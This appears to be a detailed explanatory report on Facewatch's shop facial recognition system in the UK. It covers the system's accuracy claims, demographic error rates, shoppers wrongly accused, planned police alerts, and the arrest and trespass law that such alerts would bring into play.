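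In the same example, the software gave the right answer for about 999,800 of the million faces, or 99.98%. The match with Facewatch's figure is a coincidence, and there is no evidence that the company calculates its figure this way. But a system could truthfully advertise 99.98% accuracy whether two or 1,000 of every 10,000 alerts were wrong. In this example, even a camera that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate.

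To get from one wrong match in ten to two in 10,000, the second algorithm and the analysts would have to reject about 998 of every 1,000 false matches while letting all the true ones through. This is harder because the two algorithms probably make related mistakes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition software from around the world, explains in *FRTE Demographics* that false matches arise mainly because two people's faces really are similar, even in excellent photographs. Amazon's software and the analyst are therefore more likely to wrongly match two lookalikes that SAFR has already matched than a random pair. Facewatch could still reach its figure with a stricter first threshold, which would leave fewer false matches for the later checks to remove.

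The share of police alerts that are wrong depends largely on how often people in the "most serious" category go shopping. If they made up 1% of the watchlist and 1% of the visits by listed people, true and false matches would fall by the same proportion, and the share of wrong alerts would stay about the same. But someone listed for a single violent incident may visit far less often than a habitual shoplifter. There would then be fewer true matches for each false one, and a police alert would be more likely than a shop alert to concern the wrong person, unless Facewatch set a higher threshold or checked more carefully.

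### Errors by ethnicity, sex and age

False matches are not spread evenly across the population. In NPL's Corsight test, Black women had by far the highest rate at the lower thresholds, while white volunteers had almost no false matches. These are the results with the watchlist of about 180,000 images:

| Group | Threshold 40 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 10.24% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
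| Black men | 3.14% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| Asian women | 4.34% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Asian men | 2.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| White women | 0.24% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| White men | 0.35% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

At a threshold of 40, the false match rate was 4.31% for women as a whole and 1.52% for men. It was 5.54% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.88% for those aged 42 and over. All these differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large.

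At 55, a threshold that some forces have used, NPL found no statistically significant differences between groups and judged the software equitable. But there were only seven false matches at that setting, which NPL acknowledges is too few to reveal a difference. The averages imply that five of the seven involved a single Black woman, whom the software wrongly matched on about half of her walks past the camera. One person's results can't establish a pattern for a whole group, but hers suggest that false matches may fall repeatedly on the same people. A shopper who resembles someone on the watchlist could set off an alert on every visit to her local supermarket.

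The differences in missed matches were smaller. At 55, the software recognised Black men on 94% of their passes and white men on 86%, a gap that was not statistically significant. Recognition varied slightly more by place and day, from 84% at one Oxford Street deployment to 93% at Piccadilly Circus. Shops may do worse, because many of Facewatch's watchlist entries come from shop cameras, while NPL's watchlist consisted of well-lit, front-facing photographs. According to the US National Academies, the best software of 2023 found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million people when it had good mugshots, but accuracy "falls off sharply" in poorer conditions.

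The Home Office says in *Live Facial Recognition technology to catch high-harm offenders* that NPL found no bias in the algorithm for its new police vans "at the settings used by the police". The settings matter because the Corsight results changed from unequal to apparently equal when the threshold rose by five points. Real deployments can also produce unequal errors for other reasons, such as where police put the cameras and who is on their lists. Big Brother Watch says 80% of the people misidentified by facial recognition in London in 2025 were Black.

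NPL has also found demographic differences in retrospective facial recognition. The Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database returned the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person was among the images searched, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). But it was also more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports higher error rates for women, older people and people with darker skin. The Home Office has since bought a replacement from Idemia, and NPL found no demographic differences in that algorithm, according to Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance*. Large differences are therefore avoidable, but a shop can't assume that its supplier's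 software is free of them.

NIST's tests cover many more algorithms than NPL's but use still photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, none taken from video surveillance, and found that most made more false matches for some groups than for others. In its continuing tests, NIST compares pairs of good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each algorithm's threshold to allow three false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall, then measures how far each group's rate differs from that. NIST warns that the differences will be magnified in searches of a list if the affected group is well represented both on the list and among the people passing the camera. A shop with many Black customers and many Black people on its watchlist could therefore see a larger gap in false matches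 between groups than it would expect from an overall test score.

### Whether anyone has tested Facewatch's algorithms

The NPL tests described here covered software from Corsight, Cognitec and Idemia, and NPL tested NEC's software in 2023. None of these companies is known to supply Facewatch.

SAFR has taken part in NIST's testing programme since May 2018. In a one-to-one test, software decides whether two pictures show the same person. SAFR failed to recognise 3.34% of matching pairs in "wild" images, which are taken without the subject posing, according to its support site. Reza Rassool, RealNetworks' chief technology officer, wrote after NIST's July 2019 report that SAFR falsely matched Black women's faces about once in 3,162 comparisons, roughly three times as often as white women's. He presented this as a good result because the difference was tenfold for a rival.

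Facewatch has described the evidence more favourably. In 2023 it wrote that modern training data had "pretty much eliminated" racial bias. It also counted SAFR among the developers whose algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches when NIST tested searches of a list in 2019. Rassool's figures come from one-to-one comparisons, so they and the claim about SAFR could both be true. But a threefold gap in one of NIST's tests is hard to reconcile with the claim that bias has been almost eliminated.

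The 2019 error rates don't apply directly to a shop. NIST's usual setting in such tests allowed one false match per 10,000 comparisons, but a shop compares every visitor with everyone on its list. With 1,000 people on the list, nearly one in ten unlisted visitors would match somebody. Facewatch must therefore use a much stricter setting, and nobody outside the company knows how large SAFR's demographic gap is at that setting.

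The results are also old. RealNetworks returned to NIST's tests of searches against a list in 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*. By August 2026 the gaps between developers had narrowed, according to Singal (2026) in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*. SAFR may have improved since the tests, and Facewatch may have replaced it.

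There is still no public independent test of the system Facewatch runs, including its cameras, watchlist, thresholds, two algorithms and analysts. The College of Policing tells forces to treat NIST's results as only a starting point and usually to measure their own algorithm on realistic data. NPL's method would work in shops with few changes. A few hundred volunteers could walk into a sample of stores, first with their pictures on the watchlist and then without, while an outside body counted the correct alerts, false alerts and misses for each group and timed the analysts.

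## What happens in the shop, and when the wrong person is stopped

A shop alert tells a guard or manager that someone who has just come in may be on the watchlist. Facewatch calls the alert a "recommendation" and leaves the response to each retailer's procedure. Responses can range "from no action to an intervention", so one shop might keep an eye on a woman whom another would order out after the same alert.

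### What staff do with an alert

The guard first has to find the customer and compare her with the pictures. If he thinks she is the person on the watchlist, he can watch her from a distance, walk up and offer to help, or ask her to leave. Offering to help lets a thief know she has been noticed without accusing her of anything. If she steals something or turns violent, he can call the police, as shops did long before facial recognition.

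Facewatch's publicity emphasises the gentler responses. Its chief executive, Nick Fisher, said in remarks carried by Convenience Store that a fast alert gives staff time to "prepare, de-escalate". But staff will generally tell the person to leave, according to Big Brother Watch's *Private Sector Use of Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The group may overestimate how common this is, because it hears mostly from people whom shops have thrown out, while people whom guards only watched have nothing to complain about and may never know.

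Sainsbury's promises in *We must put safety first in our stores* (2026) that trained staff review every alert before acting on it. The statement does not specify what staff may then do, or how sure they must be before ejecting someone.

The Co-op Group, a different business from Southern Co-op, decided against the technology partly because of this step. Its public affairs director, Paul Gerrard, told a parliamentary committee in September 2024 that he could not see what helpful intervention an alert would lead to. According to Big Brother Watch's summary of his evidence, he also worried that staff who confronted people after an alert would face more violence. Facewatch argues that warnings protect staff. Both could be right, depending on whether guards respond to a warning by keeping their distance or by confronting the person.

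### Innocent people on the watchlist

The documented mistakes arose at three points. A wrong entry puts an innocent person on the watchlist. In a false match, the software and whoever checks its result mistake one person for another. In a wrong approach, staff go up to someone other than the person the alert was about. Newspapers tend to call all three misidentification, but better software would prevent only false matches.

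Byron Long, 66, bought a £7 packet of cat treats at a B&M in Cardiff Bay on 9 April 2025. When he came back on 29 April, a member of staff called him a thief in front of other customers and told him to leave. He was accused of stealing goods worth £75 on the earlier visit. Long eventually obtained the CCTV footage, which showed him in a Red Bull Formula 1 jacket, paying for the cat treats (Shipton, 2025, *Shopper falsely accused following misuse of facial recognition technology*).

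The software correctly matched Long to his entry on the watchlist. The mistakes were in the shop's report and in Facewatch's review of it. In reply to Long's complaint, Michele Bond, Facewatch's head of incident review, said that authorised users "must confirm the accuracy of the information provided" and that the company had suspended the user responsible.

Big Brother Watch took this as evidence that Facewatch had not investigated the accusation, despite its promise to review every incident. Bond's reply doesn't quite establish that, because a reviewer may have read the report, found an offence and a witness in it, and approved it. But footage clearing Long existed, and a reviewer who insisted on seeing it could have caught the error before anyone called him a thief. According to the complaint, nobody has explained to Long how the £75 accusation came about.

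Staff at a Home Bargains in Salford ordered Danielle Horan out in May 2025. More than a week later, the Fallowfield branch refused to let her in when she was shopping with her mother. According to Facewatch's record, she had left two multipacks of toilet paper, worth £10, in her trolley while she paid for other things. *High street chain apologises over facial recognition ban*, by Saatchi and Quinn, reports that she had paid for them and that both companies later blamed a staff error. The software had recognised her correctly, although the article opens by blaming it for identifying her as a thief. Without a shared watchlist, the mistake would probably have affected her only in Salford.

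Ian Clayton, a 67-year-old retired health and safety professional from Chester, was in a Home Bargains in February 2026 when staff told him to put everything down and leave. He made a subject access request and found that the system had wrongly associated him with a shoplifting incident, according to SmarterArticles. This probably means that his picture was attached to somebody else's theft. A guard could easily make that mistake when picking a face from a week of images from a busy door. The witness statement might then describe a real theft accurately, and Facewatch's reviewer would have no reason to reject it.

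A government spokesman said in response to Clayton's case that nobody should be wrongly accused because of errors in facial recognition, GB News reported. If a guard did pick the wrong face, the spokesman was wrong to blame facial recognition.

### A false match in Manchester

In February 2024 a teenager known publicly as Sara went into a Home Bargains in Manchester to buy chocolate. Within a minute a worker told her she was a thief. She told the BBC that staff searched her bag, led her out and said she was banned from every store using the facial recognition technology (*'I was misidentified as shoplifter by facial recognition tech'*, 2024). Facewatch later wrote to her admitting an error, but the BBC did not report what kind.

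It was a false match. Facewatch admitted to Sara in correspondence that its software and its "super-recogniser" had mistaken her for someone else, according to Big Brother Watch. The group was supporting her legal claim, so it is not neutral, and Facewatch declined to discuss the case with the BBC. But the reported admission is specific, and the other accounts don't contradict it.

Facewatch's analyst looked at the pictures in this case and made the same mistake as the software. The shop worker then also failed to notice the difference. Big Brother Watch attributes such failures to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system even when it is wrong. Sara told the staff she was innocent, but a thief would probably have said the same, so a guard who already believes the alert learns little from a denial.

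### The right alert and the wrong customer

Three staff members approached Warren Rajah in the Elephant and Castle Sainsbury's early in 2026 and asked whether he shopped there regularly. One looked back and forth between him and a phone, then nodded to the others. They told him to leave. When he asked why, they pointed him to a poster about facial recognition, Pavlyuk reported in *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*.

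Rajah was not on the watchlist. Facewatch found no incidents or alerts associated with him, and Sainsbury's accepted that its staff had approached the wrong person. The Independent's *Sainsbury’s slammed after facial recognition error mistook customer for offender* blames the software in one line and the staff in the next. The second explanation matches what both companies have said.

Facewatch also told Rajah that it "did not play any part" in the approach. His own data played no part, but staff were looking for someone because Facewatch had sent them an alert, and without it they would have had no reason to study his face. They were able to compare Rajah in person with the picture, and still mistook him for the person in it.

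On 6 August 2026, Matt Arnold, 46, was at a self-service checkout in the East Dulwich Sainsbury's, waiting for someone to approve his alcohol. He had scanned his shopping and his loyalty card. Two managers refused to serve him because of an incident "earlier in the week", and he was told that the cameras had flagged him, according to Asian Trader's *Sainsbury’s pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged*. Facewatch said it had sent a "correct alert" and that the store had made a human error in handling and communicating it. Sainsbury's also blamed human error.

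Neither statement identifies the person the alert was about. If it was another customer, staff approached the wrong person, as they did with Rajah. If it was Arnold, the software correctly matched him to an entry that should not have existed, or that did not justify throwing him out. The remark about an earlier incident is consistent with both explanations, because the managers could have been reading another man's record or a false one about Arnold. The first explanation seems more likely because Facewatch said the error happened after the alert, but the companies have not confirmed it.

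Facewatch describes a suspension, like the one at East Dulwich, as a precaution that stops alerts to one store while the retailer reviews its practice and retrains staff. Sainsbury's told Asian Trader that it asks for one whenever a customer complains. This makes sense when staff have approached the wrong person, because the problem is in the store. But if an entry is false, the person can still trigger alerts in every other shop that receives them until Facewatch removes the entry.

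### Cases with too little detail to sort

Other accounts show that people complained of false accusations, but not how the accusations happened. Staff at a Sports Direct in Rotherham accused Craig Hadley of being a fraudster, according to Big Brother Watch's *Wrongly accused of being a fraudster at a shop using facial recognition* (2025). Lavinia McIntyre, a 56-year-old former police officer, had to leave a Budgens after staff wrongly identified her as a shoplifter, according to Big Brother Watch's *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition* (2026).

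Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026) describes a woman who was on record as having stolen a pair of shoes the year before. She may be Anamaria Mihai, whom SmarterArticles lists as misidentified at a Sports Direct in Woolwich in April. The record could have been a false report about her or a true report about a woman who looked like her.

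According to TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’*, staff at a Budgens told a woman that she had stolen "loads of meat" the week before, but she and her husband had not been to that shop for months. If staff had the date right, her face should not have been in the week of door images they could use to make a report. This suggests that the system matched her falsely or staff approached the wrong person, unless they used an older picture.

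### Getting an answer

A shopper who wants to know what happened usually starts with the sign at the entrance. The Sainsbury's poster has a QR code that leads to more information, but some shops' signs are hard to find. Long's complaint included photographs of a sign hidden by B&M's automatic doors. In July 2025 the BBC programme Rip Off Britain visited five Home Bargains stores in Greater Manchester. One had one sign instead of two, on a door that slid it out of view as customers approached. At another, a display of plants hid a sign. Saatchi and Quinn reported that only five of the 50 shoppers the programme questioned knew Facewatch was in use, although 40 said they were happy for it to scan their faces.

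Clayton rang the number on the poster and heard a recording telling him to send an email, according to SmarterArticles. Facewatch's privacy notice gives a phone number for its data protection officer, so the company may handle calls to the two numbers differently.

The next step is a subject access request. Big Brother Watch advises people to send one to the shop and another to Facewatch, each with a picture of an identity document and a photograph of their face. The ICO's online service, *Make a subject access request*, generates the email for them, but the ICO does not see the reply.

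Facewatch told the BBC that the law requires "appropriate identity checks" before it can disclose sensitive information. Without them, anyone with a photograph of a neighbour could ask what shops had accused him of. But Rajah had to send a copy of his passport to a company he had never dealt with to find out that it had no record of him. Facewatch's privacy notice also allows it to keep information from the request, other than the proof of identity, for up to six years.

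An access request is most useful for challenging a wrong entry, because the entry is still on record. Horan received a report setting out the accusation and could answer it. Long received less information, and Big Brother Watch complained that Facewatch had left the incident data out of its response to him.

If shop staff pick out the wrong person, Facewatch may have nothing to disclose. It sent Rajah back to Sainsbury's, which had the footage and the staff who could explain their actions. If the system makes a false match, the best evidence is the alert, but once Facewatch has deleted it, the only remaining record may be about someone else.

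Once people know the accusation, they can ask Facewatch to correct or erase it. Horan repeatedly emailed the companies to demand that they look at the evidence, and they lifted her ban three days after investigating further. Her claim could be checked because the report named a specific purchase and she remembered paying for the toilet paper. Someone accused of hiding an item under a coat has no receipt to look for, and the shop may no longer have the footage by the time a reply to an access request arrives.

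In four of the cases, the retailer apologised and offered a voucher as a goodwill gesture. The amounts seem to follow no common scale. B&M offered Long £25, which he refused as an insult. Sainsbury's offered Rajah £75, and Home Bargains offered Horan £100. Arnold got £150 from Sainsbury's and gave it to a food bank, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*.

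People can also complain to the ICO, which expects them to raise the problem with the retailer first. Big Brother Watch had complained on Long's behalf by September 2025. By February 2026 the ICO had confirmed that it was seeking information from B&M and Facewatch. Shipton (2026), in *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*, calls this an investigation, though a request for information may be only the start of one.

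Few people are likely to go to court. Sara brought a claim against Facewatch and Home Bargains with Big Brother Watch's help, Biometric Update reported. Big Brother Watch's *Landmark legal challenges launched against facial recognition after police and retailer misidentifications* describes it as one of two challenges that were the first of their kind in the UK. The group retold her story in its February 2026 briefing without mentioning a judgment or settlement. Its guide also suggests writing to an MP. In October 2026, people whom shops had wrongly accused gave evidence at a House of Commons event with the MP Allison Gardner, according to SmarterArticles.

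### Are the errors "extremely rare"?

Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (May 2026) said that 21 innocent people had contacted the group over the past year after shops using the technology wrongly flagged them. Its *Woman falsely accused of theft in a Home Bargains store* (June 2025) gave a figure of more than 35. The lower figure does not necessarily mean that complaints fell, because the earlier count has no stated starting date and may include people stopped by the police.

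Responding to the Guardian's reporting of individual cases, Fisher called "these three errors" extremely rare among the more than 500,000 alerts Facewatch sends each year. Retail Gazette reported that he attributed them to human error in how stores carried out their procedures. Three errors in 500,000 alerts is about one in 167,000. If all 21 of Big Brother Watch's cases involved Facewatch, the rate would be about one in 25,000.

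But these rates include only known complaints. To be counted, a shopper has to realise that facial recognition was involved, find a campaign group or a journalist, and be willing to talk about being called a thief. Facewatch's own accuracy claim, if it means the share of alerts that show the right person, implies about 100 wrong alerts in 2025, five times the number of people who contacted Big Brother Watch. Guards presumably noticed some of these mistakes before they did any harm.

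The Metropolitan Police have reported a much higher error rate for their own cameras. In the first months of 2024, one in 40 of their live facial recognition alerts was false, according to the BBC. The police use different software and lists, so the figure doesn't necessarily apply to shops. But officers speak to the people their system flags and can establish who they are, whereas a guard who tells the wrong customer to leave may never find out.

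Two of the three kinds of error also need a different comparison from the number of alerts. Wrong approaches should be compared with the number of times staff confront someone, and wrong entries with the number of people on the watchlist. If staff act on only one alert in ten, they have about 50,000 chances a year to confront the wrong customer, rather than 500,000. Facewatch has published neither the number of confrontations nor the size of its watchlist.

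A face match can be correct even when the accusation that put the person on the watchlist is false. Suppose the watchlist held 50,000 people and one entry in a hundred was false, so that 500 of them were innocent. If each of those 500 went into a participating shop once a month, they would set off 6,000 alerts a year, all of which would count as correct in a test of face matching. Innocent people might set off more than their share of alerts, because thieves who know that staff caught them have a reason to stay away.

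"Human error" fairly describes what happened to Long, Horan and Rajah, but it doesn't explain Sara's case, in which the software was wrong too. The phrase also treats staff as separate from the system, when the system depends on them. Facewatch's privacy notice describes algorithms that filter possible matches before "humans take over", and the company relies on shop staff to write the reports and make the final check. If they make a mistake at either stage, a customer is wrongly accused however good the software is. Retraining staff at one store or suspending one user may prevent a repeat there, but the next error could come from any of the thousands of stores in the network.

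### Which errors a police alert would carry forward

If a watchlist entry were wrong, a police alert would pass the error on to officers. They could compare faces to confirm that they had found the person in the picture, but that would not show whether the person had committed an offence. The accusations against Long and Horan involved £75 and £10 of goods, so on their own they would probably not put anyone among "the most serious offenders", though Facewatch has not defined the term. A false report that someone had threatened a cashier with a knife might put that person in the category.

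Long had a police caution for something unrelated to theft, and Big Brother Watch argued in his complaint that a false public accusation of shoplifting could have put him at greater risk of arrest. An officer who looked him up might have taken the caution as support for the shop's accusation.

Police alerts would also pass on false matches that the software and Facewatch's analysts had failed to catch. Shop staff might be able to stop them, depending on who sends the alert, which remains unclear. If the retailer sends it, a guard could look at the customer first and click "no match". If the system contacts the police itself, as The Next Web describes, officers could be on their way before anyone in the shop had looked at the customer.

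Officers can ask people who they are, which helps if the watchlist entry includes a name, but confirming someone's identity can still take time. In February 2024 the Metropolitan Police's cameras near London Bridge wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker. Officers held him for 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints. He told the BBC that they let him go only after he handed over a copy of his passport. The BBC understood that a family resemblance might have caused the mistake.

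If staff approached the wrong customer, that mistake would not be in the alert sent to the police. Rajah's face was not in the message that Sainsbury's staff received, so it would not have been in one sent to the police either. But officers arriving several minutes later would have to find the right customer by comparing strangers with a picture, as the staff did, or ask the staff to point him out. If they chose the wrong man, they would be expecting somebody dangerous and might treat him that way until he could show who he was.

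## What the police receive and what they can do with it

Officers trying to find one customer among many would rely heavily on the message that sent them to the shop. Facewatch has not published an example of a police alert or a list of what one would contain. It has said more about the case files that Facewatch Live compiles, which the police receive separately, after the event.

| | Police alert | Facewatch Live case file |
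|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A live match with someone in the most serious category | An incident that a shop reports |
| Contents | Not disclosed | Incident report, CCTV footage, witness statements |
| Recipients | "Police", with no force named | Participating forces, none of them named, and possibly the national unit Opal |
| Delivery | Not disclosed | Through the Facewatch Live platform |
| Status in early December 2026 | No public evidence of use | Beta testing since 23 October |

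### The instant alert

Officers would need at least the shop's address, the time and a picture. Facewatch could send the police the same information that guards get, with the address added. That might be enough to find a man in a supermarket. An officer deciding whether to arrest him would also want to know his name, what he allegedly did, who saw it and whether a court has barred him from the shop. Facewatch often has no name, and court orders are more likely to be in police records than in a shop's.

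The alert could go to a force's control room, where staff take 999 calls and assign cars, or straight to officers' phones. Essex Police already has an app called Alert. When a shop reports an incident, the app notifies other members of a local scheme, and officers can reply by chat. The force gave it first to neighbourhood officers in Basildon. The app isn't connected with Facewatch, but a similar arrangement would let a shop's message reach an officer before anyone in the control room had decided whether to send a car.

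Facewatch offered something similar years before its current police alert, which it believes is a UK first. Privacy International's *Authorities Must Act on Police Face Surveillance Network by the Backdoor* quotes a template agreement that Facewatch had uploaded to G-Cloud, the government's purchasing site for online services. Under the agreement, police could add pictures of major crime suspects and missing people to the watchlist and get an alert when any of these people entered a subscribing shop. The shop would see neither the pictures nor the alerts.

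The template doesn't prove that any police force signed up. If the older service ever ran, the main change in 2026 is that most of the faces on the watchlist come from shops. Under the template, the police chose the faces and already knew why they wanted each person. Now an officer may know nothing about the accusation until the alert arrives.

### The case files

Facewatch Live can submit case files to participating forces and, according to SmarterArticles, share data with Opal, the national police intelligence unit for organised acquisitive crime (theft, burglary and similar offences by groups). Opal looks for links between crimes in different force areas and does not send out patrols. If a gang steals razor blades in Leeds on Monday and in Derby on Tuesday, each local force has one small theft, but Opal may recognise that the thefts are linked.

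Facewatch has not disclosed whether Opal, a national intelligence unit, would get whole files or extracts, or whether anyone would first remove incidents that show no sign of organised crime. Without that filter, Opal could receive the picture of a woman accused of leaving toilet paper in her trolley.

A local force can treat a file like any other crime report, interview the witness and look for the suspect. If nobody knows the suspect's name, officers can run the picture through retrospective facial recognition. Police make more than 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds over 19 million custody photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The government's guide, *Police use of facial recognition*, describes how police used a custody photograph taken 14 years earlier to identify a man who had tried to attack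 a woman after she got off a bus.

Shops can benefit from these searches without face-matching cameras. Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the Co-op Group, which rejected live facial recognition, sends police an "evidence pack" with CCTV and body-camera footage, and that some forces compare the images with custody photographs. The case files could therefore help police identify thieves even without live alerts from Facewatch.

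### Which forces take part

Facewatch says it has formal data-sharing arrangements with police forces "when supporting investigations", according to Salivio. That could mean a standing agreement for police to accept alerts, or only a procedure for handing over footage when a detective asks.

Facewatch won't name the police forces that accept its files. At least two forces, Cleveland Police in July 2024 and North Yorkshire Police in February 2025, responded to freedom of information requests by refusing to confirm or deny whether they held information about the company. Both argued, in almost identical wording, that an answer "would cause operational harm". The refusals are not evidence that either force uses the system, since a force with no connection to Facewatch might give the same reply to avoid exposing forces that have one.

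The secrecy is hard to justify for the case files. Shops have to put up signs with Facewatch's name on them, so thieves can already find out which shops use it. Similar arrangements at other forces are already public. Devon and Cornwall Police has publicised its use of the rival platform Auror, and Bedfordshire Police appears in its facial recognition supplier's marketing. Naming the forces would also tell a wrongly accused shopper where to send a subject access request. Secrecy about the live alerts is easier to justify, because a list of forces that respond to them would also show offenders where police don't.

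### Four seconds and the journey to the shop

Forces commonly aim to reach emergencies within about 15 minutes in towns and 20 in the countryside, and allow much longer for less urgent calls. Even if the four-second and nine-second figures measure the same thing, the five seconds saved are about half of one per cent of the 15-minute target.

The alert looks better than an ordinary phone report. Andrew Goodacre, head of the British Independent Retailers Association, said in about 2023 that retailers had told him they were waiting more than two hours to report a crime and then getting no response, according to Eastern Eye's *Use facial recognition to arrest shoplifters, retailers tell Met*. Waits that long are typical of non-emergency lines, not 999. An automatic message would avoid the queue, and a guard would not have to make a call in front of a violent man.

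Sending matches straight to the police would also remove the conversation between the caller and the control room. The College of Policing's *Investigation of retail crime*, joint guidance with the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), tells police to make "a robust threat assessment" at the first contact, using a checklist known as THRIVE (threat, harm, risk, investigation, vulnerability and engagement). A caller can tell the control room that the man is shouting, has picked up a bottle or has just left. If the control room received only a match at the door, staff would know only that he had probably come in. They would have to ring the shop, which would take far longer than four seconds, or send a car without knowing what was happening.

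In October 2023 the NPCC published a Retail Crime Action Plan, in which forces committed to prioritise attending a shop if someone had used violence, if staff had detained a suspect or if officers needed to be there to secure evidence. The UK government's *Fighting retail crime* called these commitments important. They followed complaints, including one from the Co-op earlier that year that police had not attended 71% of the serious incidents it reported. A facial recognition match when someone enters a shop meets none of the three conditions. Unless forces adopt a new rule for police alerts, an alert about a listed person walking quietly round a shop should get lower priority than a report of an injured cashier.

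Police facial recognition avoids the problem because officers wait near the camera. Bedfordshire Police had 135 alerts from 43 deployments between September 2025 and May 2026, according to NEC's *Effective, intelligence-led use of technology to target crime* (2026), a case study by the force's supplier. The alerts led to 57 arrests, 63 checks on whether offenders were keeping to their conditions, and seven other outcomes. Officers therefore arrested someone after 42% of alerts, using a list of people the police were interested in. Facewatch's alerts would probably lead to arrests less often, because some people would leave before officers arrived and many would not be wanted for anything.

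### One alert and three legal positions

Suppose a camera in a Leeds supermarket matches a man to a watchlist entry at 2 p.m. and two officers arrive at 2.12. According to the entry, he threatened a cashier with a bottle in April and left with some whisky. Nobody has charged him. The officers' powers depend mostly on facts that may not be in the alert.

In the simplest case, a court has already issued a warrant for his arrest, perhaps because he missed a hearing about something else, and the alert only tells police where he is. Once officers have established who he is, they can arrest him, even if they don't have the warrant with them. The arrest doesn't depend on the shop's accusation or on what he is doing in the shop. The officers can then search him if they have reasonable grounds to believe that he is dangerous, or that he is carrying evidence of an offence or something he could use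 to escape.

Facewatch is unlikely to know about the warrant, so somebody has to check his name against police records. If the alert has no name, officers in some forces can photograph him and search for his face with a phone app. South Wales and Gwent police use one, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reported that other forces were quietly adopting the technology.

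Police also call people "wanted" when there is no warrant but they want to arrest them for an offence. The ordinary rules in the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 then apply. An officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect the person, and the arrest must be necessary for a reason the Act recognises, such as finding out who the suspect is, protecting someone or allowing a prompt and effective investigation.

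In the second case, a court has barred the man from the supermarket, possibly through a criminal behaviour order, which courts can make after a conviction. Going into the shop without a reasonable excuse is then an offence in itself, with a maximum sentence of five years. The officers would need to check that the order was still in force and covered this branch. If so, the match gives them grounds to suspect an offence, and they can arrest him if that is necessary.

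Speed matters much less here. If the man has gone by 2.12, he has already committed the offence, and the picture from the door is evidence of it. Police could arrest him the next day, but they would have to ask for the record soon because Facewatch keeps alerts for no more than a week.

Breaching other court orders has different consequences. If he is on bail on condition that he stays away from the shop, officers can arrest him for breaking that condition and take him before a court, but the breach is not a separate crime. If he is under a civil injunction, breaking it is contempt of court, and police can arrest him on the spot only if the judge attached a power of arrest. Officers could not tell from a label such as "barred" which of these applied.

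The third case, in which there is no warrant or order against him, is probably the most common and certainly the most difficult. The officers may talk to him, but he need not answer, and they cannot hold him just to ask questions. Big Brother Watch calls it a fundamental principle that people should not have to identify themselves to the police. There are exceptions. For example, a uniformed officer can demand the name and address of someone they have reason to believe has behaved anti-socially.

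The supermarket may have banned him itself. A shop gives the public permission to come in and can withdraw it from an individual, who trespasses if he returns. Trespass of this kind is a civil wrong, so police cannot arrest him for it. Staff can ask him to leave and use reasonable force if he refuses, and officers can stand by to prevent a fight. If he is on Facewatch's watchlist but nobody has told him to stay out, he is not trespassing and has the same permission to enter as any other customer.

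The officers could still arrest him for the incident in April if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that he did it. Another person's account can provide those grounds, but the arresting officer has to hold the suspicion, so it is not enough that a Facewatch reviewer found the shop's report convincing. An officer with only a face and the word "violence" would have little to assess, whereas the cashier's statement and footage of the threat might be enough. The case file and the alert could therefore be much more useful together than separately, because the file could provide the grounds for an arrest and the alert could tell police where the suspect is. Even then, if police already know his name and address, they may be able to invite him to an interview instead.

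To search him before an arrest, they would need reasonable grounds to suspect he was carrying stolen goods, a weapon or tools for theft. Under the official code on stop and search, officers cannot use a person's previous convictions as the reason, and an unproven accusation from April is weaker than a conviction. It would be different if a guard had just seen him put a bottle under his coat, or if police had recent intelligence that he was carrying a knife.

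### When walking in is burglary

In England and Wales, a person who enters a building, or part of one, as a trespasser with intent to steal commits burglary, even if they take nothing. If the man knows that the supermarket has banned him and goes in to steal more whisky, he commits burglary as soon as he enters. If he goes in to buy a loaf of bread, he is only trespassing.

A customer who is not banned can still commit burglary by entering a part of the building that is closed to the public. The government's factsheet describes a man who stole from the staff areas of a store. South Wales Police identified him with the phone app, and he was charged with two commercial burglaries and shop theft. In theory, a court might find that anyone who enters a shop to steal has exceeded the owner's permission, but prosecutors normally charge ordinary shoplifters with theft, not burglary.

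Police can also arrest someone they reasonably suspect is about to commit an offence, so they would not have to wait for him to pick up the whisky. They would, however, need evidence of what he intended. If he had emptied the same shelf three times that week and came back with a foil-lined bag, they would have some, and carrying the bag might itself be the offence of going equipped for theft. A single accusation from eight months earlier would be weak evidence of why he had come in today.

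To rely on burglary law, a shop would also have to show that the man knew about the ban. Facewatch does not promise to tell people they are on its watchlist, so the shop would be wise to give him written notice and keep a copy.

### Scotland and Northern Ireland

The law in Northern Ireland is close to that in England and Wales. Burglary has essentially the same definition, and police have similar powers of arrest. Instead of criminal behaviour orders, courts there use anti-social behaviour orders, and breaking one is an offence.

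The law differs more in Scotland, which has no offence of burglary. The nearest equivalent, theft by housebreaking, requires overcoming a building's security, and walking through an automatic door does not meet that test. A banned man might instead commit an offence under the Civic Government (Scotland) Act 1982, which applies to people found in premises without lawful authority in circumstances that suggest they meant to steal. Scottish courts can also make anti-social behaviour orders, and breaking one is a crime.

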